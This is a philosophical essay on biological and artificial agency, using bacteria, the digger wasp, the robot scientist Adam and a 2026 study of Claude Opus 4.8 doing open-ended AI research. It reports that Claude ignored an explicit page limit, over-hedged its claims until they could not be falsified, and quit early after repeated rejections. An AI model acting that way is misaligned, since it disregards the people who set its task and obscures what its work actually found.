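The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accepts that agency arises from evolved mechanisms, but argues that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations. He sees it as a phenomenon that needs such an explanation, like photosynthesis. Natural selection gave animals vision, but explaining vision also requires describing optics and nerves. Similarly, selection explains why hares run from foxes, but not why a particular hare turns left, which depends on the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is. Ball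 hopes for a general theory of how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between goals.

Ball's reply answers the charge that agency must be mysterious. But DiFrisco and Gawne can say that neuroscientists already study why hares turn left, and that biochemists worked out the bacterium's signalling pathway without a theory of agency. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond flexibly. The essay is sympathetic to the concept but concedes that no proper theory of agency exists yet. It quotes Potter's suggestion that the way forward is to find measurable indicators of agency's different dimensions. So DiFrisco and Gawne are right about what the concept has achieved so far, though Ball may be right about its potential.

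They also disagree about whether bacteria have a small degree of agency. DiFrisco and Gawne compare saying that they do to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little, which explains nothing about how flight evolved. This is a fair warning about the word "agency", but anyone explaining flight would still want to know which parts of the wing came first. A memory used to compare the present with the past is a plausible early part of whatever people use to make decisions.

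### The wasp at the burrow

Philosophers have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* to show how behaviour can seem purposeful until someone interferes with it. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to inspect, and comes out to pull it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual telling, one experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never once pulled the cricket straight in. The repetition makes her behaviour look like a routine triggered by a cricket at the entrance, rather than care for her young.

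The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first made these observations in the nineteenth century. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced how later writers had repeated the story and found that they had usually left out Fabre's finding that wasps from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later observers also found that wasps varied.

The doubts weaken the contrast that the wasp was supposed to illustrate, though they don't show that she deliberates. Inspecting the burrow again may even be sensible if something has just disturbed the cricket. Changing a system's surroundings is still a good test, since it is also how we discover that bacteria swim towards things they can't digest. The results show the range of conditions in which a system reaches its apparent goal, and that range can differ between individuals of one species. Human habits also fail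 when conditions change, as when a person keeps pressing the button of a broken lift.

### A robot that studied yeast

The bacterium does not act to find out whether a claim is true and, as far as anyone knows, neither does the wasp. The first machine with a strong case for doing so was Adam, a laboratory robot that Ross King and colleagues described in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that enzymes must drive certain chemical reactions in yeast, but they had not identified the genes that encode some of these enzymes.

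For each missing enzyme, Adam looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched for similar genes in yeast. This gave it hypotheses of the form "gene G encodes enzyme E". It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to work out which nutrients should affect growth differently in a strain without G than in ordinary yeast. Its robotic equipment took the strains from a freezer, grew them with and without those nutrients, and measured their growth. Its software then compared the growth curves statistically. The equipment could start more than a thousand such experiments a day.

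Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. King and colleagues checked some of the conclusions by hand and confirmed that three genes each encode the same enzyme, which helps to make the amino acid lysine. People may have missed these genes because removing one of several genes that do the same job has only a small effect on growth.

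### A system that wrote two papers

Adam could investigate only one kind of question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a much more general system the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables. The system was the language model Claude Opus 4.8, running in a program that let it use a computer, search the web and delegate tasks to copies of itself. For each question it had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to run the model, plus credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

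The system did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding program, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the system to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

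The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported. In the paper on tables, the system tried a few signals of changed data without success and concluded that no such signal inside the model would help. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". In the paper on personas, the system planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both reviewers thought its initial ideas resembled their own and that it had made some minor but interesting findings.

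The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The study also covered only two questions, a small sample, though a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. They also mention a similar comparison in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in which experts judged papers by AI systems against published originals. Because a system might find the answer to a published question online, Ahmed and colleagues' design gives weaker evidence that a system worked out the answer itself.

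### Both machines on the three-part test

The test derived from Jessica Taylor's argument in *puzzles for physicalists* sets three conditions for judging and experimenting.

**Claims that can prove wrong.** Adam's hypotheses were specific enough to be false. Their connection to yeast also didn't depend only on someone interpreting them, because the symbol for a gene determined which strain the robot took from the freezer. Claude's claims covered far more, and several proved wrong. But when its reviewing software criticised a draft, Claude tended to narrow its claims and add caveats, and one of the human reviewers complained that the paper was so hedged that it obscured what the system had found. A claim with enough caveats can no longer be wrong, so Claude met this condition less clearly by the end than at the beginning.

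One way to check whether a system picks interventions for what they would reveal is to give it the answer first and see whether it still does the experiment. Adam underwent a similar test by accident. Biologists had already published good evidence for six of its 20 hypotheses, but the database Adam relied on was incomplete. Adam tested those six hypotheses and ran no experiments on the enzymes whose genes were in its database, as expected if it was experimenting to fill gaps in its records. Its designers had chosen the general form of every experiment, but not which strains and nutrients to combine.

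Claude designed its own experiments, some of them badly. In one, it trained a model on a harmless tone and checked whether harmful behaviour followed. In its own final review, it objected that a negative result was "close to definitional". An experiment with two possible outcomes provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average if one outcome is 99% likely beforehand, compared with 1 bit if both are equally likely. Other experiments were much more informative. When Claude compared its method for controlling personas with a rival method, giving each the same amount of training, the result overturned the main claim of its paper. Claude therefore passes, though it often chose its experiments poorly.

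**Revising claims in the light of results.** Adam used growth curves to accept or reject each hypothesis, but it couldn't question the model of metabolism it used to make predictions. Claude revised more freely. It gave up its more exciting claims when experiments went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or misreported data. When a later test seemed to reverse its conclusion about tables, it checked the statistics and found an error. Its usual fault was to revise too readily, abandoning promising ideas after small experiments.

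So both machines pass, provided that they can hold claims without being conscious. The rejections don't count against Claude, since the test is whether a system experiments, not whether it does so well enough to publish.

### Whether passing makes a machine an agent

On functional accounts, a machine that passes is an agent of at least one kind, because it uses information to choose actions that serve a goal. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, observes that AI researchers usually take this for granted, while sceptics treat it as a manner of speaking, like saying that a detergent cleans stains. Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of which of its movements are actions. We can contrast outputs that come from learning with outputs that come from a circuit fault, but this contrast doesn't show that the machine is active in any substantial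 sense.

King's team gave Adam its goal, and Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude its questions and told it to aim for a publishable paper. One objection is that such machines are not agents because their goals belong to their designers. Quanta Magazine distinguishes machines programmed with people's goals from genuine artificial agents, which would formulate their own. But a research assistant who receives a question from a professor is still an agent, and so is a soldier who follows orders. Wong likewise says that machines can act even if artificial agency depends on human agency. How much a machine works out for itself matters more than who gave it its goals, as with Block's table machine. Adam worked out which tests to run, within narrow limits, and Claude set itself many intermediate goals, such as finding out whether a rival method worked better.

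The objection is stronger in Claude's case. If it had the goal of producing a publishable paper, we would expect it to change its approach after failing repeatedly. In the work on tables it went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject" from its own reviewing software. It kept adjusting the text, then stopped with more than half its budget unspent. This resembles the wasp's behaviour at her burrow, and it suggests that the goal guided Claude's individual steps better than its overall plan. Claude also ignored some explicit instructions, such as the nine-page limit. Ignoring them doesn't show that it had goals of its own, because it could fail to pursue one goal without pursuing another.

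The other main objection is that nothing is at stake for a machine. If Adam's experiments all fail, Adam is no worse off, whereas a bacterium that never finds food dies. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to come from its own self-maintenance, and neither machine maintains itself. Bourrat and Barron offer a related test, which they limit to living things. The test is whether something placed at random in its normal environment could keep itself going and reproduce. A free-living cell could, but a heart could not, so they attribute any goal to the animal the heart belongs to. If we extended the test to machines, Adam would fail because it needs people to supply it with power, yeast and repairs, and we would attribute its goals to the laboratory as a whole.

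This is a good reason to deny that things can go well or badly for Adam, but a weaker reason to deny that Adam judges. Whether a gene encodes an enzyme doesn't depend on what happens to whoever makes the claim, and a dying biologist with nothing left to gain can still be right or wrong about it. The bacterium is the opposite case, since its life depends on finding food but it never tests a claim.
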